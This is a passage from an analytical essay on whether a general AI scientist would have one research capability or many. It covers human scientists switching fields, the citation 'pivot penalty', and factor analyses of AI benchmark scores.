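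She thinks coordination survives the arguments for disunity. She grants Dupré's point that different fields sort the same things into different kinds, but argues that this makes it more important to work out how the kinds are related. She also thinks coordination can work without universal laws, as in the world Cartwright describes, as long as researchers can make progress on causes that cross from one field to another. In biogeophysics, for example, researchers found that microbes affect the electrical conductivity of the ground, so geophysical instruments can now help in studying microbes without digging them up.

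Potochnik's paper is about the sciences, not about what one researcher could learn. Her peafowl biologists cited the hormone studies without needing the skills to do them. If such coordination is enough, a general AI scientist might not need to master every craft. It could be a set of specialised agents with a coordinator that chooses which agents to query and combines their answers.

### One capability or a committee

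Developers already build systems along these lines. Jimenez and colleagues describe a design that they compare to a research group. One agent proposes models, another criticises them, a third tests them against data and a controller coordinates the rest. Their system, Denario, divides its work among cooperating agents in a similar way, and they report that it found the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity free of unphysical behaviour. Other designs divide the work by subject. In SciAgent, for example, a coordinator passes each problem to a specialist subsystem.

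We might call such a system one capability or a committee, and counting its agents doesn't settle which it is. A university has experts in every field, but nobody would call it a scientist. Chollet observes that science as an institution fits many accepted definitions of intelligence, but that we don't call it intelligent because it isn't enough like a person.

A useful test of whether one learner can acquire many crafts is whether people have to redesign it to add a field. Chollet distinguishes situations that are new to a system from those that are new to its developers as well. A system that handles only the first sort may be relying on what its developers foresaw. The Decoder reports a clear case found by ARC Prize and researchers at Duke University. In effect, the people who wrote software for one particular game had supplied the skill, because Claude Opus 4.6 using that software scored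 97.1 per cent on that game and 0 on an unfamiliar one.

Chollet applies a similar rule to his benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He excludes software made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to every customer. The criterion has to apply to the model and its software together, because the software can greatly affect the score. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the more helpful software even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

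For a research system, redesign would mean that people who know the new field choose the steps, write special tools or decide what counts as a good result. Giving the system data, instruments and money would not count, since a human scientist who changes fields needs those too. Many cases will be borderline, so it would be better to record how many hours of expert work each new field takes. If the tenth field takes as many hours as the first, the system is a collection of specialists that people add one at a time. If the hours fall towards zero, it makes sense to speak of one capability, however many agents there are. A coordinator that could train its own new specialists would therefore count as having one capability, but a single network would not if experts had to retrain it for every subject.

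### Fields without data

Some fields have very little data for a learner to use. Walker gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind trained it on more than 150,000 structures that experimenters had worked out, and it works well for proteins built from the 20 or so amino acids that life on Earth uses. Meteorites contain hundreds of other amino acids. Walker says the obstacle to predicting proteins made from those is the absence of data, not the algorithm or its size.

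She is right about AlphaFold, which is an excellent specialist and one of the clearest examples of skill that comes from data. A later version, AlphaFold 3, also covers chemically modified amino acids and other molecules, so the range of such a system can be extended, but only as far as there are examples to learn from. King makes the related point that people give such a system its problem, its data and its measure of success.

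The one-learner view is about systems that can also collect new data. A biochemist curious about a meteoritic amino acid would have no data either. She would reason from general chemistry, make a protein that contained it, and measure the result. An AI system with access to a laboratory could do the same, so the obstacle would be the cost of getting the data. The organisation that runs the main public archive of protein structures estimates that replacing one costs about $100,000 on average. A learner that needed 150,000 examples would therefore need $15 billion, and one that needed 150 would need $15 million. In a field with no archive, whether one learner can acquire the craft depends mostly on how efficiently it learns, which is what Chollet wanted to measure.

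### Slow feedback

A learner also has to find out whether it was right. Chollet's scheme allows for feedback that is partial, delayed or missing, and many scientists face all three. An ecologist may wait ten years to see whether a forest recovers, and a historian may never learn for certain whether a charter was forged.

Feedback is easier to get in instrument design. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes a program that searches for designs for gravitational wave detectors. Physicists can calculate how sensitive a proposed design would be, so the program can evaluate designs without anyone building them. It found more than a dozen new ones that should in theory be more sensitive than the existing detectors. Although feedback on sensitivity was plentiful, the physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues studied these designs for half a year and still did not understand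 why they worked.

Where no such calculation exists, a system could practise by predicting the results of old experiments. Its developers would have to ensure it had not already read those results, and it would have few failures to learn from, because journals rarely publish them. It could also set itself goals. Krenn and Champion describe agents that are rewarded for taking actions whose consequences they cannot yet predict, and that learned to play many computer games without seeing the score. An agent could use this artificial curiosity in any field where it can act and observe, but it would learn only as fast as observations came in. Defenders of the one-learner view should therefore expect the same system to take far longer to learn forest ecology than computational chemistry.

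### Taste in problems

Good scientists also know which problems are worth working on, and this judgement may differ from field to field. Krenn and Champion include this judgement among ten questions for a research programme they call the philosophy of autonomous science. The programme aims to turn qualities such as curiosity, surprise, interest and understanding into goals that a computer can calculate and that don't depend on being human. They ask whether the criteria for interest depend on the field or are universal, and leave the question open. In one of Krenn's projects, more than a hundred research group leaders in Germany's Max Planck Society rated how interesting they found over four thousand ideas generated by an AI system. He and Champion say they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting.

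Some parts of taste do seem to have a general form. One candidate for measuring surprise is the amount by which evidence changes someone's beliefs:

surprise = Σ P(H|E) × log₂ [P(H|E) / P(H)], over all the hypotheses H

The historian whose odds that the charter was forged rose from 1:4 to 12:4 was surprised by about one bit. A geologist could use the same formula, but it doesn't account for how much the charter gave away, which would matter a great deal to a historian.

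IBM found the same division of labour in 2013 when it built Chef Watson, a program for inventing recipes. The team estimated novelty by how much a new dish would change the distribution of known recipes, a measure that would work for almost anything. But to estimate whether people would like the dish, they needed data on flavour chemistry and on which smells and tastes people find pleasant. Chefs confirmed that many of the results were new and good to eat.

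If scientific taste works like this, a learner would need to pick up each field's sense of what is useful, some of which it could learn from reviews, grant decisions and the problems that people went on to study. Jimenez and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They think AI will be superb at working through possibilities already implicit in what we know, but that people will still have to frame the important questions. They also think that perhaps the great majority of papers only work through such possibilities, so an AI with these limits could still be a competent researcher in many fields.

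### What the view predicts

Suppose a system that does good machine learning research moves to soil science with no change to its design. On the one-method view, it should be competent soon after learning the local facts. On the many-practices view, it should keep making beginners' mistakes until it has worked alongside soil scientists or they have rebuilt it. The patchwork view gives no firm prediction about learners, though Cartwright advises moving in small steps. On the one-learner view, the system may start badly but should improve rapidly once it receives data and feedback.

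The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores between March and September 2026 looks like this pattern but doesn't test it, because developers released new models throughout those months. A proper test would follow one system whose design stays fixed. The testers would also have to say beforehand how much data and feedback should be enough, or a defender could blame every failure on too little of either. Proteins made from unusual amino acids would be a good subject. The testers could let the system choose 1,000 structures for a laboratory to measure, then see how well it predicted the next hundred.

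## Whether research skill carries over between fields in human scientists

Human scientists who change fields provide a similar test of the one-method and many-practices views. An experienced scientist working on a problem outside her field should clearly do better than an educated person who has never done research if the one-method view is right, and about as badly if the many-practices view is right. Psychologists have tested this by giving researchers an unfamiliar problem and watching them work on it for about half an hour. Economists and others have studied what happens to researchers' papers after a change of subject.

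### Soviet farms and cola

In 1983 James Voss and two colleagues asked people how they would raise harvests if they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and harvests had been poor for several years. The participants were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialised in other regions, chemists, and students taking a course on Soviet domestic policy. Schunn and Anderson describe the results in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (1999). Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was, then proposed a few abstract solutions. The Soviet specialists also backed theirs with long chains of argument. The chemists did no better than the students, and both of these groups went almost straight to a long list of concrete proposals.

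This result seems to count against a general scientific skill, but nobody in the study had to run an experiment or explain a result, so the chemists could not use much of what they were good at. They may also have had the relevant skills but lacked the facts to apply them, because it is hard to break the problem of Soviet harvests into parts without knowing how collective farms worked.

Jan Maarten Schraagen's 1993 study was closer to research. He asked people to design a study for the makers of Coca-Cola that would find out what people taste when they drink it, compared with Pepsi and a store brand. The participants were psychologists who studied the senses, psychologists from other areas, and graduate and undergraduate psychology students. According to Schunn and Anderson, the psychologists from other areas worked as systematically as the specialists. They first made sure they understood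 the problem, then chose a type of study and filled in the details, and they ran through the study in their heads to look for problems. But other specialists rated the designs from outside the area much lower. Those designs were logical but probably wouldn't have worked, for practical reasons.

### A simulated memory laboratory

Neither study let people see the results of their ideas and try again, as scientists do. Schunn and Anderson therefore built a computer simulation of a laboratory. The problem they used was the spacing effect, the finding that people remember more when they spread their studying over time than when they do it all at once. Psychologists disagreed about its cause, and the problem was easy to explain to outsiders.

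They gave everyone two theories of why spaced study improves memory. According to the first, people associate what they learn with the context they learn it in. Context changes over time, so spaced study ties a memory to more varied contexts, making it more likely that one of them will resemble the context of the test. According to the second, the mind uses the gaps between encounters with an item to estimate how long it will need it, so it soon forgets an item it encountered at short intervals.

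The participants were 4 professors who studied memory, 6 professors of social or developmental psychology, and 30 undergraduates from a range of subjects. The two groups of professors had published about equally overall, but the memory researchers averaged 20 publications on memory and the others 1.5. Schunn and Anderson split the students into a stronger and a weaker half by their scores on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test.

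Participants designed experiments by setting six variables: how many times people studied a list of words, the time between study sessions, whether the context changed between sessions, the delay before the test, the type of test, and the context of the test. They could vary up to four at once. They predicted the results, then saw the "actual" results, which a computer generated from a mathematical model of memory with a little noise added. The context of study had no effect in the model, which was strong evidence against the first theory. Participants had up to 40 minutes.

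Schunn and Anderson decided which skills were general by writing each one as an if-then rule. They classed "if a variable is not relevant to the hypotheses, hold it constant" as general because it has nothing to do with memory, and "if you are studying memory, consider varying the type of test" as specific. They could measure ten general skills and three specific ones. Several of these skills concern interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another.

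| Skill | Classed as | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Design experiments to test the theories | General | All the professors mentioned the theories while designing, as did 64% of the stronger students and 6% of the weaker ones |
| Keep experiments simple | General | The non-memory professors designed the simplest experiments; half the students tried to vary more than four things at once |
| Choose sensible values, such as ones far enough apart | General | No professor broke these rules; on average 38% of the stronger students and 33% of the weaker ones broke each |
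| Keep other settings the same from one experiment to the next | General | Only the weaker students did worse than the rest |
| Predict the broad shape of an interaction, not its exact size | General | Professors did this much more often than students |
| Relate results to the theories | General | All the professors did; some students in both halves never did |
| Support conclusions with evidence | General | All the professors did; 39% of the stronger students and 33% of the weaker ones relied only on opinion about at least one theory |
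| Read the effect of one variable from a table | General | Memory researchers 94% correct, other professors 82%, stronger students 78%, weaker students 73%; not statistically significant |
| Read an interaction from a table | General | The two groups of professors did equally well; the stronger students did worse, and the weaker ones rarely succeeded |
| Ignore noise | General | Professors almost never reported an interaction that wasn't there; students did so more often |
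| Know which variables are likely to interact | Specific | Memory researchers varied the type of test more often than the other professors |
| Match the delay before the test to the gaps between sessions | Specific | Memory researchers always did; everyone else often failed to |
| Avoid tests so easy or so hard that they show nothing | Specific | No memory researcher ran one; 17% of the other professors and 14% and 25% of the students did; not statistically significant |

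When Schunn and Anderson pooled the general skills, the two groups of professors did equally well and far better than the students. On the specific skills, the professors who did not study memory did no better than the students. The stronger students were only slightly ahead of the weaker ones on the general skills, which suggests that the professors' advantage did not come only from being clever.

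All four memory researchers concluded that the first theory was wrong, but far fewer of the professors from outside the field did. As in Schraagen's study, the outsiders used a sound procedure but reached weaker answers.

### How much the simulation could show

With groups of four and six, even a large difference between the professors could go unnoticed. Schunn and Anderson expected no difference between the two groups on the general skills and did not want to make that result too easy to get. They therefore marked any comparison where a gap as large as the one they saw would arise by chance less than 20 per cent of the time, instead of the usual 5 per cent. This makes individual rows of the table less trustworthy, because about 8 of the 39 comparisons (three for each of 13 skills) would be marked even if there were no real differences. The pooled gap between professors and students on the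 general skills is much firmer, since one that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

The choice of experts matters more, because the study tests transfer within one discipline. The cognitive and social psychologists worked in the same department and had spent their careers comparing groups of people in experiments. In a later chapter, *Acquiring Expertise in Science*, Schunn and Anderson correctly point out that the two fields have different conferences, journals, theories and methods, and they defend treating them as different domains on that basis.

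The simulation also left out much of what a memory researcher knows. Schunn and Anderson picked a problem free of jargon and supplied the theories and variables, and nobody had to find participants or notice that a procedure had gone wrong. They say there are other specific skills that they could not measure reliably. The ratio of ten general skills to three specific ones therefore reflects what the computer could record and is not an estimate of how much of research is general.

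Their comparison with chess is still useful. Chess masters remember positions from real games extremely well, but lose this ability when the pieces are placed at random, so they seem to rely on recognising patterns they have met before. A scientist working on an open question can't rely on recognition as much, and has more use for rules such as varying one thing at a time.

### Fish sores and staff appraisals

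A better test would have each group work in two fields that are further apart. Harrison and Schunn (2004), in *The transfer of logically general scientific reasoning skills*, did this with 11 graduate students in biology, 17 in industrial psychology (the study of people at work), and 33 undergraduates. Everyone did two tasks with the same underlying structure. One was to find out how six variables, including water temperature and acidity, affected the growth of a bacterium that causes sores on fish. The other was to find out how a manager's characteristics, such as writing skill, affected the objectivity of staff appraisals.

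The graduate students explored more of each variable's range than the undergraduates, took more notes, and interpreted the data more accurately. The undergraduates changed an average of 1.42 variables from one experiment to the next and the graduate students 1.23, where 1 is ideal. The graduate students' performance did not differ significantly on any measure between their own field and the other one. They had higher scores than the undergraduates on university entrance tests, but within the sample these scores didn't predict performance.

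This is better evidence than the memory study that experimental habits carry over, since biology and industrial psychology have little in common. But the graduate students did no better in their own field, which also suggests that the tasks required little specialist knowledge. In each task Harrison and Schunn reversed the known effect of one variable, which should have surprised a specialist. The students interpreted that variable no better in their own field than in the other, and no better than the undergraduates did. Harrison and Schunn suspect that established researchers would have done better, and note that the graduate students were not very accurate in either field.

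Dinsmore, Zoellner and colleagues (2021), in *Profiles of Experts' Cognitive and Metacognitive Processing*, watched 11 university scientists investigate a box that lay outside all their fields. The scientists poured water into a funnel at the top and measured what came out at the bottom, which might be twice as much as they had put in, or nothing. The biologists, chemists, psychologists and physicist mostly worked in similar ways, dividing their effort in much the same proportions between observing, interpreting and repeating trials. The psychologists' explanations were less precise on average, and they were more willing to say that several explanations might fit. Eleven people are too few to tell whether these differences were due to discipline, and the study had no novices for comparison, so we don't know how much the scientists' training had helped.

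### Where general skills come from

If people acquire general research skills while training in one field, those skills may be by-products of learning to work in that field. Schunn and Anderson's later chapter reports that undergraduates who had just finished a research methods course did only modestly better on the basic skills than students who had not yet taken one. *General and Specific Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, an earlier conference version of the memory study, reports that people can pick up some field-specific skills with very little experience and that some general skills are not unique to scientists.

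The field people train in also matters. In 1988 Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett reported that graduate training in psychology or medicine made students better at statistical reasoning about everyday problems, while training in chemistry did not. Their explanation was that chemists rarely have to deal with messy, uncertain causes. A chemist who works with pure bismuth, for example, has little reason to worry about whether her sample is typical. So a general skill seems to grow only in fields where people have reason to use it.

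Researchers who study science teaching still disagree about how much of scientific reasoning is general. According to *Domain‐general scientific reasoning abilities in kindergarten independently predict the mathematics ability* (2025), one side holds that general reasoning skills help students learn new subjects, while the other holds that each science has its own methods and styles of reasoning. The second view draws partly on Crombie's list of styles. *Measuring university students’ ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* (2023) reports a consensus that the narrower skill of constructing an argument has both general and field-specific parts, but no agreement about which parts are which.

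In 2019 Giovanni Sala and colleagues studied a related question, whether training the mind on one activity improves unrelated abilities. They combined earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, of training programmes that used chess, music, video games and memory exercises. People improved at tasks similar to the ones they had practised, but the benefit to unrelated abilities was about zero once the researchers allowed for placebo effects and unpublished failures. This gives reason to doubt that practising one demanding activity improves thinking in general. It doesn't count against the transfer that Harrison and Schunn found, because their two tasks required the same procedure.

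### The pivot penalty

Participants in these experiments did not have to produce research that anyone would use. In *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2021), Hill, Yin and colleagues used about 26 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 and about 1.8 million patents to measure what happens when researchers move away from their previous work. Nature published a later version of the paper in 2025.

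For each paper, they counted how often it cited each journal and compared the counts with those from the author's papers of the previous three years. If R is the list of counts for the new paper and P is the list for the earlier ones, the size of the pivot is

Φ = 1 − (R · P) / (|R| |P|)

where R · P is the sum, over all journals, of the two counts multiplied together, and |R| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts. Suppose a psychologist's recent papers cited a memory journal 30 times and a general psychology journal 40 times, and her new paper cites the general journal 8 times and an economics journal 6 times. Then R · P is 320, |R| is 10 and |P| is 50, so the pivot is 1 − 320/500, or 0.36. A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions as before scores 0, and one that cites only new journals scores 1. For patents, they used the technology codes of the earlier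 patents that each one cited.

They then counted how many papers were among the 5 per cent most cited in their field and year. This was true of 7.4 per cent of the papers with the smallest pivots and 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. Some of this gap might come from differences between the people who pivot and the people who don't, so Hill and colleagues also compared each researcher's papers with one another. A researcher's smallest-pivot papers were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be highly cited than the rest of her work, and her largest-pivot papers were 1.8 points less likely. About three-quarters of the gap therefore remains within a researcher's own work.

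Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less likely their papers were to be highly cited. This held in 93 per cent of 154 fields, and the decline has grown steeper over five decades. Among patents, 8.0 per cent of those with the smallest moves, or pivots, were highly cited, compared with 3.8 per cent of those with the largest. Large pivots were even rarer among the top 1 per cent and the top 0.1 per cent of papers, which is evidence against the hope that outsiders, though they often fail, occasionally make the biggest breakthroughs.

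Researchers might pivot because their old line of work is becoming less productive, in which case their weaker papers would be poor evidence of how hard it is to move. The COVID-19 pandemic provides a test, because it gave researchers a reason to move that was unrelated to how their own projects were going. The median pivot was 0.82 for COVID papers in 2020, compared with 0.60 for other papers, and the penalty remained severe. The penalty also remained when researchers moved because earlier findings had turned out to be wrong. But a pandemic is an unusual time to change subject, and some COVID papers may have been weak because they were rushed.

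### Citations, reputation and audience

Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, which depends on more than its quality. Well-known scientists get more credit for similar work, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. A scientist who changes fields leaves most of her reputation behind, since her new readers may not know her and her old readers may not see the paper. A pivot penalty could therefore appear even if her research was equally good in both fields.

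Hill and colleagues tested whether the penalty arises because researchers who pivot face an unfamiliar audience. When they compared papers that one researcher had published in the same journal, and so for roughly the same audience, the penalty was about 28 per cent less steep. This suggests that audience matters, but that most of the penalty has another cause. They also looked at judgements from outside the research community. Patents were 43 per cent less likely to cite the papers with the largest pivots than those with the smallest. When a company received a patent that was a large pivot for its inventors, its share price rose by less, which implied that the patent was worth 29 per cent less. Investors probably don't care about an inventor's connections among researchers.

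They also found that papers with large pivots tended to combine sources that other papers rarely combine, but drew less on the combinations that a field normally relies on. This fits the explanation that newcomers bring new ideas but don't know enough of the field's established work. Schraagen's psychologists were in a similar position.

Even so, papers with the largest pivots were highly cited nearly half as often as the average paper, so moving into a new field makes success less likely but does not rule it out.

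### People who move early

Students have little reputation to lose, so Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 doctoral applications to a large American university. In 38.5 per cent of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the doctorate. After allowing for grades and other differences, an average-sized change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15 per cent. Students admitted after such a change were also slower to graduate, and at any given time were about 11 per cent less likely to finish than comparable students who had not changed subject.

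However, the students who changed subject published about as much as the others, and other researchers cited their papers about as often. The one-learner view predicts this, since the students seem to have taken extra time to make the move and then caught up. The evidence isn't conclusive, because admissions committees had already picked the most promising applicants, and students usually publish with supervisors who know the field. Many of the moves were also between closely related subjects. Even among the larger changes, one of the most common was from physics to astronomy.

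Staying with a topic can also be a disadvantage when the field changes. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) looked at authors at two leading machine learning conferences during the rise of deep learning, the approach behind today's language models. Researchers who stuck to their topics published slightly more, but others cited their work less. The citation gap shrank by only about a fifth when papers were compared with others on the same topic from the same year. This is compatible with the pivot penalty, because a machine learning researcher who took up deep learning kept her colleagues, her conferences and much of her mathematics.

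### Human limits and machine limits

Some of the reasons people struggle to change fields don't apply to AI systems. A biologist who takes up economics has to find time to read economics papers, and she forgets some of them. Hill and colleagues think that researchers have specialised more narrowly as knowledge has accumulated, which would explain why the penalty has grown. A language model trained on every field's papers should be less likely to overlook a field's standard combinations of ideas. It also doesn't leave a reputation behind when it changes fields. The fall from 7.4 to 2.2 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how much worse an AI system would do outside its best field.

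The practical failures in Schraagen's study are more likely to carry over to AI models. His outsiders knew how to design an experiment but not which designs would work with real drinkers, and some of that knowledge may be tacit. A model could have the same gap in any field where scientists don't write down why designs fail. Researchers could test for this by asking specialists in several fields to rate a model's designs blind, then running some of the designs, since the specialists may also be wrong.

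An AI system's good research habits are less certain to carry over between fields than a person's. A biology student who has learned to vary one thing at a time will probably do so whether she is studying fish or managers. A language model might do so when studying fish, because the biology papers it learned from do, but not when studying managers. Researchers could detect this with Harrison and Schunn's method by giving a system the same simulated experiment three times, once about fish, once about managers and once with made-up variable names. If it worked equally carefully each time, its method would not depend on the subject. They could then add facts that only a specialist would know and count how many experiments the system needed to make up for not knowing them, which is close to what Chollet means by efficiency in acquiring a skill.

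## Whether AI abilities in different subjects rise together

Testers have already given hundreds of AI models the same sets of questions, known as benchmarks, so researchers can look for a shared skill without running new experiments. On the whole, ability in one subject goes with ability in others, and the models that do best on graduate science questions also do best at programming and bank paperwork. Models differ along a single dimension even more clearly than people do, but it is harder to say what that dimension is.

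### From correlations to a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He suggested that a single general intelligence underlay performance on all the tests. The usual measure of this tendency is the correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, 0 when there is no such tendency, and below 0 when one falls as the other rises. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying dimensions that could have produced a table of correlations. A general factor is a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation on all the tests.

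A close relative, principal component analysis, is easier to work through by hand. Put every test on a common scale, so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Twelve tests then have a total variance of 12. Next, find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, keeping the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The variance of that combination is the first eigenvalue, and dividing it by the number of tests gives the share of all the variation that one dimension can capture. When k tests all have the same positive correlation r with one another,

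share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For 12 tests with a correlation of 0.79, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 11 × 0.79)/12, or 81 per cent, of the variance in scores. For 12 unrelated tests it would account for one-twelfth, about 8 per cent. In people the share is typically 40 to 60 per cent (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

Factor analysis proper adds an assumption about where a score comes from:

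score on a test = loading × general factor + a part peculiar to that test

A test's loading is how strongly it depends on the general factor. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so two tests with loadings of 0.89 would correlate at 0.79. If only one test in the set measured some scientific craft, that craft would be counted in the part of the score specific to that test, and the general factor would not include it.

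### One factor in 96 configurations

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which gives every model the same tests in the same way. Zhu used the data as it stood on 6 July 2026 and kept 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning-effort setting. Eight benchmarks cover tasks such as answering graduate-level science questions, solving physics problems, scientific programming and following instructions. The other four imitate paid work, such as handling bank customers' requests. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve.

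Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first principal component explained 79.4 per cent of the variance, close to the 81 per cent that the formula gives from that average. The small gap arises because the average uses the models' ranks, while the component uses their scores.

Any table of 12 tests yields 12 components, so a researcher needs a rule for choosing which to keep. Zhu generated random tables of the same size and kept a component only if its eigenvalue was larger than 95 per cent of those from the random tables. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, against a chance level of 1.79. The second was 0.91, against 1.57, so Zhu kept only the first component.

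Before seeing the data, Zhu wrote down a prediction that the four work benchmarks would form their own factor. They did not, and separated only when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, which roughly matched agentic work (tasks that a model carries out in many steps with tools), academic knowledge and hard physics. The physics benchmark, CritPt, had a loading of 0.99 on the hard physics factor, and GPQA, a set of graduate questions in biology, physics and chemistry, had a loading of 0.95 on the academic knowledge factor.

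These results don't show that research-level physics is a separate ability. CritPt has a loading of 0.99 on the physics factor, so the factor measures little beyond that one benchmark. Most models also scored near zero on CritPt, so it mainly separates the few best models from the rest. The physics factor correlated at about 0.7 with each of the other two factors, and the comparison with random tables did not support having three factors.

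Zhu then hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. With a linear method, which adds up weighted scores, a model's simple average predicted 77 per cent of the variation in the hidden scores. Three factors predicted 81 per cent, which removes about a sixth of the remaining error. Three factors also did better on seven of the eight other benchmarks. But with tree learners, which split the data by a series of yes-or-no thresholds, the average did much better.

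The linear result deserves more weight, because the tree learners predicted less accurately even from the average, and 96 cases is a small sample for such flexible methods. But the advantage is small either way, so a single number contains most of the information the benchmarks give about a model, and its other scores add a little.

### Why some researchers count eight factors

Other researchers have found anywhere from one factor to eight. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found one in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, but they took their scores from the same leaderboard as Zhu, so their result is not independent confirmation. Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, collected scores mostly from developers' own reports and also found one. Zhu cites two studies that found more than one, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) and Aviya Maimon and colleagues (2026).

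| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Factors kept | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 1 | 79% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | |

Maimon and colleagues relied partly on Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, the variance of a single test. That rule tends to keep too many components when there are nearly as many tests as models. If 60 models took 44 unrelated tests, chance alone would give a largest eigenvalue of about 3 and more than a dozen above 1. Some of the eight factors may therefore be noise. But 44 benchmarks cover more kinds of task than 12 do, and factor analysis can't find an ability that no test measures. The choice of rule also matters in Zhu's data, where a criterion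 that rewards closeness of fit selected four factors rather than one.

Most of these analyses used one total score per benchmark. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) instead analysed the answers that more than 4,000 openly available models gave to individual questions in six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a smaller factor for each benchmark, including one for GPQA. When they shuffled the questions randomly among the benchmarks, some of the more flexible structures still fitted well. This suggests that what the questions have in common beyond the general factor only partly matches their grouping into benchmarks.

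There is also some evidence of a second dimension. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, published Greg Burnham's analysis of its benchmark data, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Burnham found one large component and a second that was only just bigger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on the second were good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and mathematics, and he named it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

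Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a similar pattern even though their method deliberately left it out. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score depends on α × (C − D) and is 50 per cent when capability equals difficulty. They acknowledged that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do, but it predicted scores well on most benchmarks with enough data. Among the exceptions, Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

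So the specialisation found so far follows what companies choose to work on more than any boundary between sciences. Epoch AI also found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.79 between benchmarks in different categories. If each category depended on a separate ability, the correlation should have been higher within categories. However, Epoch warns that each estimate rests on few models and depends heavily on which ones the testers included.

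### Whether the general factor is falling

Krakauer claims that the general factor in AI has risen and fallen. He grouped models by period and analysed each group's scores on four benchmarks: broad knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). The first component explained 79 per cent of the variance up to February 2023, 92 per cent in the following year, 80 per cent from April 2024 and 64 per cent from September 2024. He attributes the fall to developers moving away from a shared approach of building ever larger models, towards reasoning at length, using tools and specialising in code.

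The 79 per cent figure is based on three models and the 64 per cent figure on four. In the best-supported comparison, which adds GPQA to the four benchmarks and has seven models in each period, the share falls from 92 per cent to 77 per cent. By the formula, those shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. With seven models, a single measured correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from about 0.46 to 0.98. Averaging ten correlations reduces this uncertainty less than it would if they were independent, because all ten come from the same seven models.

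The benchmarks were also getting too easy. The average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods, and the best MMLU scores seem to be levelling off at about 94. When most models score near the top of a test, the remaining differences between them are largely luck, which isn't correlated across tests. Correlations would therefore fall even if the models' abilities were as closely tied as before. Krakauer knows that a saturated benchmark is useless for factor analysis, but he still reads the falling correlations as a real divergence between models.

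He also subtracted the general component from the scores and found that seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off, where gaining in one ability means losing in another. But the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. His five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so removing the component is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average, and a model that is above its average on some tests must be below it on others. With five tests and equal variance left in each, the average correlation has to be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, so we would expect a figure like his even if there were no trade-offs.

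Among the ten, competition mathematics and GPQA still correlated after the subtraction (+0.59), as did school arithmetic and short programming tasks (+0.53). This suggests a difference between hard reasoning and routine execution, which would cut across the sciences. But the correlation between mathematics and GPQA fell from +0.92 in one period to +0.13 in the next, so it may not last.

Krakauer's own comparison with random data showed no second factor in any period with enough models to run it. Zhu also found none in 2026, using newer and harder benchmarks. The general factor may have weakened in 2024, but there is little evidence that it did.

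### Models that improve together

AI abilities in different subjects might rise together because later models are better at almost everything. Similarly, among children aged three to twelve, taller children know more words. Height doesn't help anyone learn words, but height and vocabulary both increase with age, and the correlation would nearly vanish within a single school class.

Suppose that release date accounts for half the variation on each of 12 benchmarks and that the benchmarks otherwise have nothing in common. Any two of them would then correlate at √0.5 × √0.5, or 0.5, and the first principal component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.5)/12, or 54 per cent, of the variation, which is within the range for human intelligence tests. Krakauer found that release date accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variation on each of his five benchmarks, so half is not an extreme assumption.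 Epoch AI also notes that release date can produce correlations between benchmarks that cover a long period with few models, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

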